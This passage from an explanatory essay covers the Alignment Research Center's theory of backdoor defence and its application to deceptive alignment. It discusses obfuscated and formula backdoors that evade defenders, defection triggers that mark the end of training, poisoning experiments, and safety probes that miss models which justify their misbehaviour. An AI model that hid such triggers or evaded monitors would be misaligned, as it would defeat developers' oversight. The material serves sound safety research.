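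The attacker cannot shorten the path by much. The input t reaches a leaf in f that fixes two bits and a leaf in g that fixes k bits. Together the two leaves fix at most k + 2 bits, so at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ of all inputs reach both. Since f and g disagree on all of these inputs, the fraction must be at most ε, so k must be at least 15.

The attacker could instead commit to an f with many deep leaves, so that clean inputs also look suspicious. But at most 1 in 16 random inputs reaches a leaf at depth 9 or more, because each such leaf receives at most 1 input in 512 and f has at most 32 leaves. The same bound applies to triggers that already reach a deep leaf of f, for which the attacker could use a shallow g.

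The general proof is similar. If t reaches depth j in f and depth k in g, then 2⁻ʲ⁻ᵏ ≤ ε. A random t satisfies 2⁻ʲ > δ/s with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case 2⁻ᵏ < εs/δ < δ/s, so the defender rejects.

The proof needs the input bits to be independent, as they are when all inputs are equally likely. Suppose instead that x₁ and x₂ differ with probability only 10⁻⁹ on inputs drawn from D. A tree that returns x₁ and a tree that returns x₂ then disagree with that same probability, even though each checks only one bit. This breaks the step that bounds the depth, but it doesn't prove that defence is impossible for other distributions. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar rules would work for other functions that are constant on large regions, and perhaps for other distributions.

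### In what sense defence is easier than learning

Christiano and colleagues describe defending decision trees as strictly easier than learning them, which is a claim about speed. They did not know whether an efficient algorithm could learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples, but efficient algorithms are known for learners that can choose their own inputs. The defender has the tree and can run it on any input, so relearning it already gave an efficient defence.

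The depth rule is much faster than known learning algorithms, which generally need a number of examples or queries that grows at least in proportion to n. The defender runs the tree once and draws no examples. If drawing an example takes about as long as running the tree, no learner for this class can be as fast as the rule.

A natural class that is impossible to learn efficiently but possible to defend would separate learning from defending more sharply. Christiano and colleagues call finding one a central challenge. Their candidate is the class of polynomial-size Boolean formulas, which are circuits that use each intermediate result only once. These formulas can compute the same functions as polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can learn them if computing cube roots modulo a product of two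 large unknown primes is hard, a problem closely related to breaking RSA encryption. The impossibility proof for circuits does not settle whether formulas can be defended, because the attacker would have to write the obfuscated program itself as a small formula.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient algorithm learn it? | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently PAC learnable class | Yes | Yes, by retraining and voting |
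| Random functions with one openly stated special case | No | Yes, by checking whether the input is the special case |
| Polynomial-size decision trees, uniform inputs | Yes if it chooses the inputs; left open for random examples | Yes, by counting the bits checked |
| Polynomial-size formulas | No, if modular cube roots are hard | Left open by Christiano and colleagues |
| All polynomial-size circuits | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if one-way functions and iO exist |

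### Defences that look at the mechanism

Retraining uses the suspect function only as a source of examples and ignores how it works. The depth rule instead judges an answer by the path through the tree that produced it, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. These defences are closer to what ARC wants from explanations, because the defender learns something about why the function gave that answer.

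A natural way to extend the idea to formulas is to look at each gate. The defender would run the formula on the given input, note which combination of 0s and 1s each gate receives, and reject if some gate receives a combination that is very rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoor that this misses. With four input bits, the original is f = x₃x₄, where writing two bits together means AND. The backdoored version, with ∨ for OR, is

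g = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying out gives g = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, so g differs from f only on the input 1110. The same construction works for any number of bits n, with a single trigger of n − 1 ones followed by a zero. However large n is, every gate in g receives each possible combination of values at its inputs with probability at least 1/8 when g is run on random inputs.

The construction works because the last bit changes how the partial result passed from gate to gate behaves. When the last bit is 1, the partial result equals the most recent bit, so it is often 1. When the last bit is 0, the partial result is 1 only if all the bits so far were 1, which is very rare. On the trigger, each OR gate receives a 1 from the partial result and a 0 from its other input, as it does on many ordinary inputs when the last bit is 1 and the current bit is 0. The combination is rare only when the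 last bit is 0, and a defender who checks one gate at a time does not see that.

In the multiplied-out version, the backdoor is obvious. The formula contains the AND of the first n − 1 bits, which equals 1 on the trigger but on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs (about one in 6 × 10²⁹ for n = 100). Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a mechanistic defence for formulas might rewrite the formula before looking for rare events, but they give no general method. For circuits, iO is designed to defeat this kind of rewriting, because a defender could win the game with any efficient rewriting that exposed the special case in iO(P₂).

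Christiano and colleagues prefer mechanistic defences because, if ordinary training made a model deceptive, training a second model in a similar way to catch the problem could make that one deceptive too. A defender would not need a second model if they could recognise the part of a model that works out whether it is still in training, which would be active on a trigger and inactive on most ordinary inputs. But the researchers have few examples of mechanistic defences, and decision trees are far simpler than neural networks.

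### What the result rules out for explanations

Suppose one efficient algorithm could explain any circuit from its code, and another could use the explanation to judge whether a particular output came about in the usual way. Together they would be an efficient defender for polynomial-size circuits. If iO and one-way functions exist, there is no such defender, so no efficient method can produce such explanations for every circuit from its code alone. The same holds for polynomial-size neural networks, because the attacker can translate both circuits into weights with the same efficient procedure.

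The proof shows that the defender does no better than chance on average over random keys, so the defender's explanation method must fail on most circuits in this family, not just a few. These circuits are all obfuscated PRFs, however, and the result does not rule out a method that succeeds on every circuit of some other kind.

The impossibility result also concerns judgements about single inputs. Predicting the average output of these circuits is easy, because it is about one half for both f and g, and testing a few thousand random inputs would confirm this. The result is therefore most directly relevant to mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to detect when a particular output has an unusual cause.

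A defender who also had K would win by computing the PRF on t once and comparing the result with the answer they were given. K is only n bits long, and the attacker had it when they made f. From this, ARC concludes that a defender who observes how a model is made might detect its triggers even if the finished model is obfuscated.

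## Do these theorems apply to networks produced by ordinary training?

The theorems in the last two sections concern an attacker who deliberately chooses a bad function. In ordinary training, the developer wants a good function, but training might produce a deceptive one anyway. ARC treats the training process as the attacker, so the theorems apply to ordinarily trained networks only as far as that comparison holds.

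### The analogy, term by term

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term deceptive alignment in 2019. They meant a system that reasons about the objective its developers are training it on, and performs well on that objective unless it finds clues that it has left training. ARC calls an input containing such clues a defection trigger. The parts of the game correspond as follows:

| In the backdoor game | In deceptive alignment |
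|---|---|
| The distribution D | The inputs the model meets in training |
| The original function f | A robustly aligned model, which stays cooperative outside training |
| The backdoored function g | A deceptively aligned model |
| The trigger t | A defection trigger |
| The tolerance ε | How often the two models may differ on training inputs |
| The attacker | The training process |
| The defender | Developers who monitor the model or modify it after training |

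Some of these assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. ARC lets the attacker choose both f, which corresponds to a robustly aligned model, and D, which corresponds to the training data, because it may not be able to assume much about either. In ordinary training, nobody chooses them to make the defender's task hard. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a milder case, in which f is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The Boltzmann defence, which compares the suspect function with a nearby one drawn at random, then has to be accurate only on average over that distribution, not for every possible f.

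The game makes the defender's task too easy by choosing the trigger at random. ARC notes that an unconstrained attacker always wins, but that any particular constraint, including the random trigger, may be unrealistic.

### A cue that nobody drew at random

Since t is drawn at random from D, the trigger is a typical training input, and the attacker has to build a backdoor around it. A deceptive model's triggers are instead the inputs from which it infers that training is over, which ARC describes as lying outside the training distribution.

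This undermines the retrain-and-vote defence, whose guarantee covers only inputs drawn from D. In the earlier example, a retrained model may be wrong on up to one input in 2,000. If the deceptive model's cue appears in one training input in a trillion, the retrained model could be wrong on every input containing the cue and still stay within that limit. If D never produces the cue, the guarantee doesn't cover it at all.

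Relearning might also reproduce the deception. The suspect model behaves well on ordinary inputs, so its answers there closely resemble the data on which it became deceptive. Suppose that training on such data produces a deceptive model four times in five, and that all these models respond to the same triggers. Most of the voters will then agree with the suspect model on a trigger, and the defender will accept it. Adding voters makes this more certain. ARC concludes that the defence seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy.

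Christiano and colleagues describe both of their general defences as forms of regularisation that replace the suspect function with a similar but more normal one. This works in the game because a small ε forces the attacker to choose a strange g, but a deceptive model may not be strange in this sense. ARC worries that many regularisers favour deception, because working out how to achieve a goal is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives. If so, the starting distribution P in the Boltzmann defence could give deceptive functions more weight than cooperative ones, and the defender would probably draw another deceptive function.

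A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, similarly argues that even if deep learning approximates a preference for simple models, that preference "doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming". These are arguments about what could happen, and nobody knows how often ordinary training would favour a deceptive model over a cooperative one.

### How rare the bad behaviour must be

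ARC argues more convincingly that ε must be small compared with 1/d, because training would remove more frequent misbehaviour. This argument assumes that the number of training examples, N, grows in proportion to the number of weights. If it does, a deceptive model that survives training should have an ε small enough for a defender with unlimited time to win.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the number of training examples per weight. If a deceptive model goes wrong about once during training, then ε = 1/N. With 1,000 examples per weight, dε is 0.001, and the theorem guarantees the defender a success rate of at least 98.5%. With 20 examples per weight, dε is 0.05, and the theorem guarantees only 50%, the same as guessing, although its upper bound allows up to 97.5%. ARC adds that bounds based on the VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, which may learn better than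 theory predicts. The voting defence would benefit too, because it relies on learning.

However, ε measures disagreement only on training inputs. A model that always correctly detected whether it was in training would have an ε of zero, and could still misbehave on a large share of inputs after release. So ARC's argument is good reason to think the theorem's condition on ε holds, but the condition that the trigger be random still fails.

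### Would gradient descent write an obfuscated program?

The impossibility proof for efficient defenders uses a punctured pseudorandom function hidden by indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). ARC concedes that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. Bogdanov and colleagues note that virtually all cryptographic systems do exact arithmetic in rigid structures such as finite groups, which models that learn from noisy data do not easily express. Even a small change to such a system can destroy its security.

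ARC replies that a trained network could plausibly be "punctured and obfuscated" in a looser sense, since people still can't read most trained networks. Recent assessments support that last point. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, reports that this research is limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones and depends on laborious analysis by specialists. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that people also don't understand how a network learned its function.

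But an efficient algorithm might still be able to analyse a network that people can't read. iO hides a program from every efficient method, including those nobody has invented, whereas interpretability research so far shows only that current methods are weak. ARC's reply is a reason to take hidden mechanisms seriously in practice, but it doesn't extend the theorem to trained networks.

### What is hard to explain may be hard to learn

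There is also reason to think that training will not produce cryptographic functions. Gradient descent is an efficient algorithm, so it can't learn a function from examples if no efficient algorithm can.

Neural networks can represent cryptographic functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recounts Klivans and Sherstov's theorem that networks with only two layers of threshold units can carry out the decryption step of a lattice-based cryptosystem. If the underlying lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn all networks of this kind from examples. This shows that the weights for a function can exist even though training on examples would not find them. The theorem makes no assumption about the data, so it doesn't imply that practical networks are unlearnable.

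Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, applies similar reasoning to backdoors that an attacker plants by corrupting the labels of training examples. A hidden rule decides which inputs are triggers. Suppose the attacker's training run succeeds, so that the model misbehaves on most triggers and on few other inputs. A defender with as many similarly labelled examples as the attacker used can then learn the rule by running the same training procedure and seeing where the resulting model misbehaves. So poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the weights only through the labels. This argument doesn't apply to ARC's attacker, who chooses the function directly.

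Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and there were two kinds of hidden rule:

- Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512.
- Under the hard rule, one multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the result was at least 512. Finding the secret weights is a relative of the LWE problem.

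With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified new lists correctly 86% to 94% of the time under the easy rule. The defender's models, trained on equally many labelled lists, did so 85% to 93% of the time. Under the hard rule, both stayed at chance, between 48% and 51%. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training lists correctly, so they had memorised examples without finding the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security. The experiment therefore shows a limit of gradient descent, not of every efficient algorithm. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that neural networks of varied designs struggle to learn classes of functions whose value at one input reveals almost nothing about their value at another.

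Kaneko's defender needs a representative set of labelled triggers, which a developer worried about deception would not have. Kaneko also tried finding triggers by searching for inputs likely to make the backdoored model produce the bad response. An input counted as a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings. For k up to 2, this search worked as well as having the true labels. For k from 3 to 8, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for k = 10 most runs did not succeed within the 10,000 examples allowed. Even this defender knew in advance which bad response to look for.

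The larger gap is that ordinary training data need not contain any labels that reward defection. A deceptive model would then defect because of how it generalised from good examples, which Kaneko's theorem does not cover. The experiment still provides some evidence about this case. Gradient descent failed to find a cryptographic rule when thousands of examples rewarded it, so it seems less likely to find one when nothing does.

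### Two arguments in the other direction

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, addresses the objection that "SGD [stochastic gradient descent] is not a cryptographer". Haralambiev hypothesises that safety training can accidentally have the same effect as an attacker. Training that rewards coherent behaviour would push a model away from simple bad rules, which conflict with the rest of what it has learned, and towards elaborate justifications for behaving badly. A model that reasons in writing can also carry out much longer computations than in a single pass, so in principle its triggers could become as complex as a pseudorandom function.

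In Haralambiev's small experiments, probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) caught a model that misbehaved without justifying itself, but mostly missed one that had learned to justify the same behaviour. This is evidence of a weakness in one detection method, but not of cryptographic hardness, because all the triggers concerned a single everyday topic that a simple text filter could recognise. Haralambiev's impossibility theorem assumes that the triggers depend on a pseudorandom function, and the paper leaves open how complex such triggers become in practice.

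Bogdanov and colleagues point to a way that hardness could enter a network without being designed or learned. Researchers use fixed random layers, like the first layer in these networks, to compress data while roughly preserving distances. Even an honestly trained network of this kind contains colliding pairs of inputs that no efficient algorithm can find, under standard lattice assumptions.

This result weakens the claim that cryptographic hardness always needs a careful designer, but it is a poor model of deception. A deceptive network has to recognise its triggers, whereas nobody can efficiently find these pairs, and training that leaves the random layer fixed cannot single one out. The proof also doesn't cover networks in which training adjusts every layer.

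### Changing the rules of the game

ARC suggested four ways to replace or supplement the random trigger with something closer to deceptive alignment:

- Require the original function to be one that a learner obtained from a dataset.
- Let the attacker choose the trigger, provided that it passes a formal test that is expensive to run.
- Limit the attacker's computing budget.
- Let the defender see the attacker's whole computation, as an analogy for watching training.

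Learning from a dataset has received the most attention. If the attacker may also alter a fraction of the data, the game becomes the data-poisoning problem that Hanneke and colleagues studied before ARC's paper and Chornomaz and colleagues extended in 2025. Kaneko's theorem covers attackers who control only the labels. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) analyses a related game in which the attacker does not choose the input distribution. Its results are similar to ARC's, with a defence for every task of bounded VC dimension and a cryptographic attack that rules out defence elsewhere.

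Nobody appears to have published theorems about the other three variants in the form ARC gave them. The variant whose test takes a lot of computation may come closest to deceptive alignment, since it could represent a model that must reason at length to tell whether it is still in training. In the variant that limits the attacker's computation, a polynomial-time limit would change nothing, because the obfuscation attack already runs in polynomial time. A limit close to the computation used in ordinary training might exclude that attack, at least while iO remains so slow.

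The last variant would defeat the attack outright, because the defender would see the key. ARC has since built its plans around the corresponding idea for neural networks. In a 2026 comment on the critique of ARC's agenda, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the explanation π is something to learn over the course of training, to make sense of the model as a whole.

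## Does every surprising behaviour have a short explanation, even one that nobody can find?

ARC can learn an explanation during training only if one exists that is short enough to write down. The obfuscation attack does not settle whether one always exists, because the attacker's key is itself a short explanation. ARC's confidence that one does comes from a principle about mathematics in general, which it has turned into a conjecture about circuits.

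### Coincidences and their reasons

Mathematicians are often confident of unproved statements, as in the earlier example of the digits of π. Nobody has ruled out that every digit is 0 or 1 from some point on, but almost all mathematicians believe that the ten digits are equally common. Gowers (2023) argues in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that there would be a reason for any bias in the digits, and that nearly every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without revealing any pattern.

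The first step is an instance of Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which says that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He pairs it with a no-miracle principle. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes a coincidence as something unexpected on grounds of probability, and a miracle as something that goes against more general expectations about how the world works.

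For example, e raised to the power π√163 is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is almost a whole number. A random number would come this close about once in 700 billion tries. This one does because it equals the sum of a series that starts with two whole numbers, 640320³ and 744, and continues with terms that are all extremely small.

People can sometimes explain why something is true without being able to prove it. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

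Unsurprising facts need not have a reason. On the website Edge, the physicist Freeman Dyson gave an example of a statement he believed to be true but unprovable: the reverse of a power of two is never a power of five. For instance, reversing 131072 gives 270131, which is not a power of five. The digits of large powers of two look random, and powers of five are very sparse, so we should expect only about 6 × 10⁻²¹ exceptions by chance among numbers of more than 20 digits. It would be unsurprising if there were none.

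In *Opinion 90*, Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, says that most mathematicians believe every coincidence has a reason, and that this belief is unproved and unprovable. Gowers applies his principle only to sufficiently "natural" statements, and naturalness is hard to define. ARC wanted a version precise enough to be true or false.

### The conjecture about circuits

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman describes two versions that ARC rejected:

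- The surprising circuits turn n bits into one bit and always output 1. This fails because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and would need no explanation. Also, some natural ways of generating random circuits mostly produce circuits that ignore their input, so a constant output is not surprising.
- The surprising circuits turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Running the circuit a few times can't confirm this, but random circuits still don't behave like random functions.

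ARC therefore turned to reversible circuits, which can be run backwards because every gate gives a different output for each input. Such a circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and it has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads a reversible circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

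- For every circuit C that has P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V rejects whatever π it receives.

A random circuit here has n² layers. Each layer has n gates that act on three bits each, with the bits assigned to the gates at random. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. The choice of gates matters because if every gate were a Toffoli gate (a common reversible gate that flips one bit when two others are both 1), an input of all zeros would always give all zeros. No random circuit would then have P, and the conjecture would be trivially true.

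P is surprising if we treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all possible inputs. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart when the circuit is deep enough. Under a random shuffling, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too, so the chance that none of them does is about e to the power −2ⁿ.

With n = 20, we would expect about a million inputs to break P in a random circuit, and the chance that none does is about 10 to the power −455,000. There are only about 10 to the power 69,600 ways to assemble a random circuit of that size, so we should not expect even one to have P by chance. (With n = 10, many would, so the conjecture is about large circuits.) But some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it, because an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.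 Neyman conjectures that every circuit with P has some structure of this kind, which advice of reasonable length can point out. He thinks the advice could probably be not much longer than the description of the circuit, which would fit ARC's aim of finding explanations about as large as the network.

### Why the verifier has to be allowed mistakes

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. In coNP, every "no" answer has one. Whether a circuit has P is a coNP question, because a single input that breaks P proves that the answer is no. Proving that the answer is yes requires showing that none of the 2²ⁿ inputs breaks P.

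Deciding whether a circuit has P is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Given any ordinary circuit B with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. It leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z unless B(x) = 1. If the input ends in n zeros, the output does so exactly when B(x) = 1, so the reversible circuit has P exactly when B never outputs 1. If V never accepted a circuit without P, it would provide a short certificate for every circuit B that never outputs 1, which would imply that NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists and ARC's researchers believe that NP and coNP are different.

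Allowing V to make mistakes avoids this consequence. A random circuit almost never leaves two thirds of its bits unchanged, so V can accept every circuit that does, whatever B computes, and stay well within the 1% error limit. Its acceptance then proves nothing about B. Similarly, V could accept a circuit even if that circuit has P only when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The advice would point to the part of the circuit that tests the hypothesis, and V would not need to determine whether the hypothesis is true.

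V sometimes has to risk accepting a circuit that lacks P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Only 2ⁿ settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking P, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept all such circuits that have P, and if it cannot distinguish them from the other 63%, it has to accept those too.

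V is thus more lenient than a proof checker. It checks for any feature that makes a circuit differ from a random one in a way that could lead to P. Neyman calls the advice a heuristic argument. A working V would be a step towards the formal language for heuristic explanations that ARC has wanted since 2022.

### A warm-up with triangles

Before turning to circuits, ARC tried the idea on graphs, where it holds. Each graph has three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√n. A graph is surprising if it has far more triangles than expected, at least about n^(1.75 + ε) for some fixed ε > 0.

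With n = 10,000, the graph has about 3 million lines and a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. A graph with 100 million triangles would be about 50,000 standard deviations above the average. If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, a count that high would have a probability of about 10 to the power −530 million, but there are only about 10 to the power 90 million such graphs.

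An efficient verifier could simply count the triangles, so ARC required V to run in time proportional to the number of lines, which is too little for direct counting. The following verifier works:

1. V accepts at once if the lines are spread much more unevenly over the points than chance would allow.
2. Otherwise, the advice picks two of the three groups and gives each point in them a number. In each group, the squares of the numbers add up to 1.
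3. V multiplies the two numbers at the ends of each line between these groups, adds up the products, and subtracts the total that evenly spread lines would give.
4. V accepts if the result is much larger than any choice of numbers could produce in a random graph.

In the example, the largest result for a random graph is about 20, but a graph with 100 million triangles must give a result of at least about 100 for some choice of groups and numbers. So whenever there is an excess of triangles, the reason is that some points in one group have unusually many lines to certain points in another.

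Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which are sums over all the ways of matching the rows of a table with its columns. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle, even though computing a permanent exactly is believed to be infeasible. The triangle case is also easier because one can show that a graph has many triangles by pointing to them, whereas no input to a circuit demonstrates that the circuit has P.

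### Pushing the error below one per cent

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. ARC's researchers suspect that V could reject all but a tiny fraction of random circuits, perhaps with a longer running time. Under an extra assumption, one can turn a verifier with a 1% error rate into one with a lower rate.

A circuit is a false positive if V accepts it with some advice even though it lacks P. The advice and an input that breaks P together form a short certificate that the circuit is a false positive, so recognising false positives is a problem in NP. Since recognising circuits without P is among the hardest problems in NP, there is an efficient translation f such that f(C) lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.

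The improved verifier takes two pieces of advice, one that makes V accept C and one that makes V accept f(C). If C has P, so does f(C), and both pieces exist. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks P, and V may reject it. If V rejects f(C) for at least a fraction δ of the false positives, the error rate falls from 1% to at most (1 − δ)%. Repeating the construction with new translations lowers it further. With δ = 0.1, about 88 rounds bring it below one in a million.

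The extra assumption, called reduction-regularity, is that such a δ exists and works in every round. This is open to doubt because f(C) is not a random circuit. The translation used to prove the question hard produced circuits with an obvious structure. V may always accept such circuits, in which case δ would be zero. Chaining several translations might remove the structure, but nobody has shown that it does.

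Running 88 rounds is also infeasible in practice if each translation squares the size of the circuit, although the running time is still polynomial for any fixed error rate. A much faster method would imply that NP equals coNP, which is widely believed to be false. There are only about 2ˢ circuits with descriptions of s bits, so an error rate below 2⁻ˢ means no errors at all. V could reach that rate in polynomial time if each halving of the error rate added only a fixed polynomial amount of work.

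### Circuits that someone has made to look random

Obfuscation seems like a good way to build a counterexample. We could start with the circuit that flips every bit and repeatedly replace a small group of gates with a random group that does the same thing. After enough replacements, the circuit would still have P, but perhaps no efficient reader could tell it from a random circuit.

This doesn't refute the conjecture, which only requires that advice exists. Here, as with an obfuscated program, the maker's record is suitable advice. It consists of the original circuit and the list of replacements. If each group of gates acts on at most ten bits, V can check a replacement by trying every setting of those bits, at most 1,024 in all. The original circuit alone might not be enough, because deciding whether two reversible circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete (as hard as any problem in coNP),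 according to *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020). Finding the list from the finished circuit is a separate problem.

V can also accept circuits from many other makers without being designed for their specific methods. Suppose a random circuit takes s bits to describe, and V accepts whenever the advice is a fast program of at most s − 8 bits that prints the circuit. There are fewer than 2ˢ⁻⁷ such programs, so V accepts fewer than one random circuit in 128, which is within its allowance. It also accepts every circuit that a maker expanded from a short seed, provided the expansion fits within V's time limit. An obfuscator that takes its random bits from a pseudorandom generator is such a maker.

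A real counterexample would therefore need circuits that have P, that no short, fast program can print, and that contain no other feature V could recognise. Someone might find such circuits by a search too long for V to repeat, but the circuits couldn't have P by luck, because at large n chance would almost never produce a circuit with P.

It is also hard to prove that a family of circuits is a counterexample. If a single short argument showed that every circuit in the family has property P, that argument could itself serve as the advice. The proof would have to show that every verifier misses some circuit without showing which. It would also prove that NP and coNP differ, because a perfect verifier would exist if they were equal, and hence that the complexity classes P and NP differ. Refuting the conjecture without unproved assumptions is therefore far beyond current methods, although someone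 might refute it by assuming that certain problems are hard.

Neyman thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning it can't be proved or disproved from them. A proof would have to rule out the extremely unlikely possibility that some large circuits have P by chance. He still hopes that ARC could find a particular V that very probably works.

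### Facts that might have no reason

Some critics argue that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that, for many simple systems, the quickest way to learn what they do is to run them. If someone picks a simple program at random and finds that it has not stopped after 15,000 steps, there may be no explanation beyond the run itself.

ARC compares how unlikely a fact is with how many chances it had to occur. Ten bits can identify 1,024 cases. If each has a 1% chance of some property, about ten should have it, and none of them needs an explanation. A program that runs for a long time is unsurprising in this sense. ARC chose P so that, for large n, there are far too few circuits to expect even one to have P by chance.

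Others appeal to Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He also found that some provable statements have only extremely long proofs in one system but short ones in a stronger system. A formal language for heuristic arguments might have similar gaps. ARC replies that V does not have to treat the advice as a proof, since it only has to distinguish circuits that might have P from random ones. This answers the narrower complaint that some true facts have no short proofs.

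The more serious difficulty is that the counting argument supports only the claim that P did not arise by chance. It does not show that a short piece of advice can explain what caused P. Once lucky circuits are excluded, the rest might still have P for a reason that no short advice can describe or no fast verifier can check. ARC has sampled small reversible circuits with P and found that they all had very obvious structure. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for hidden structure, and the conjecture concerns large ones.

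In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, calls the principle the cornerstone of that agenda. He reports that ARC's researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a heuristic reason not much more complicated than the statement itself. He still considers the principle dubious, though at least somewhat plausible.

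The Hadamard conjecture is a hard test for this idea. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. For size 668, two random rows agree in exactly half their places about 3% of the time, and there are 222,778 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size would be about 10 to the power −202,000.

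Nechita (2026) recounts in *New Hadamard matrices* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a Hadamard matrix of size 668 in 2026, along with others that filled every remaining gap in the known sizes up to 2,000. He found them with collaborators and the company's model Claude. Anyone can check the matrix with a few lines of code, but Alpöge's announcement did not explain how they had found it, which Nechita considers the most convincing criticism of the announcement.

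Mathematicians know a partial reason why such matrices should exist. A matrix of size 668 can be built from four blocks of size 167, where each row of a block is the row above it shifted by one place. This leaves only 668 signs to choose and 83 conditions to meet, and the same rough calculation then predicts about 10¹⁰⁰ solutions. But by that estimate, the method stops working at sizes above about 170,000. If Hadamard matrices also exist for every larger multiple of 4, Gowers's principle implies that there is some further reason, and nobody knows one that covers all those sizes. This is less of a problem for ARC's version, because for any single size the matrix itself is short advice.

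Matolcsi worries more about behaviours whose reasons lie outside the network. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in the weights explains those events. ARC calls such facts empirical regularities. An explanation has to take these regularities as given, but it can't do the same for the model's good behaviour when asked to behave well, because that is what ARC wants to explain.

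In 2025 ARC still expected to take some logical facts as given, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. In a 2026 reply under Matolcsi's critique, ARC dropped this exception. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, taking only simple facts about the data as given. For a chess-playing model, ARC would have to predict from the weights how much less often the model wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than it could by playing out games with comparable effort. This makes the claim that explanations exist stronger and easier to test.

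Neyman writes that if the conjecture proved false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. Even a proof would not show that networks are explainable, because the conjecture concerns one property of reversible circuits. A trained network is surprising because it does so well on its training data, which anyone can confirm by running it on samples. ARC's first version of the conjecture failed because the property it used could be confirmed the same way. ARC's researchers report that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC has not worked on it directly for some time, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation.

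## How accurate must an explanation be, and do hidden triggers defeat that standard?

The no-coincidence conjecture concerns advice that separates surprising circuits from random ones. A developer who wants to know how often a model will cause a disaster needs a numerical estimate and a standard for how accurate it should be. Neyman proposes such a standard, the matching sampling principle, and sets it out in full in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Under this principle, an algorithm that has an explanation should produce an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling would in the same computing time.

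### The matching sampling principle

A network with weights θ takes an input x of n random bits and outputs a single number f(x), which might be 1 if the model's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the average of f over all 2ⁿ inputs. Running f on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of f(x). If f gives 1 on 1% of inputs, 10,000 runs typically leave an error of about 0.1 percentage points.

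Neyman writes ε² for 1/N, so a smaller ε means more computing time and a more accurate estimate. In his first version of the principle, for every architecture (the shape of a network) there is an estimator G, such that for every choice of weights θ there is an advice string π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every ε > 0:

- G reads θ, π and ε, and takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of f.
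- The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε²·Var.
- G is mechanistic.

The designer of G has to finish it before seeing the weights, so anything G cannot compute from θ in the time allowed has to come from the advice. The same advice also has to work for every ε, whether G has time for a thousand runs or a billion.

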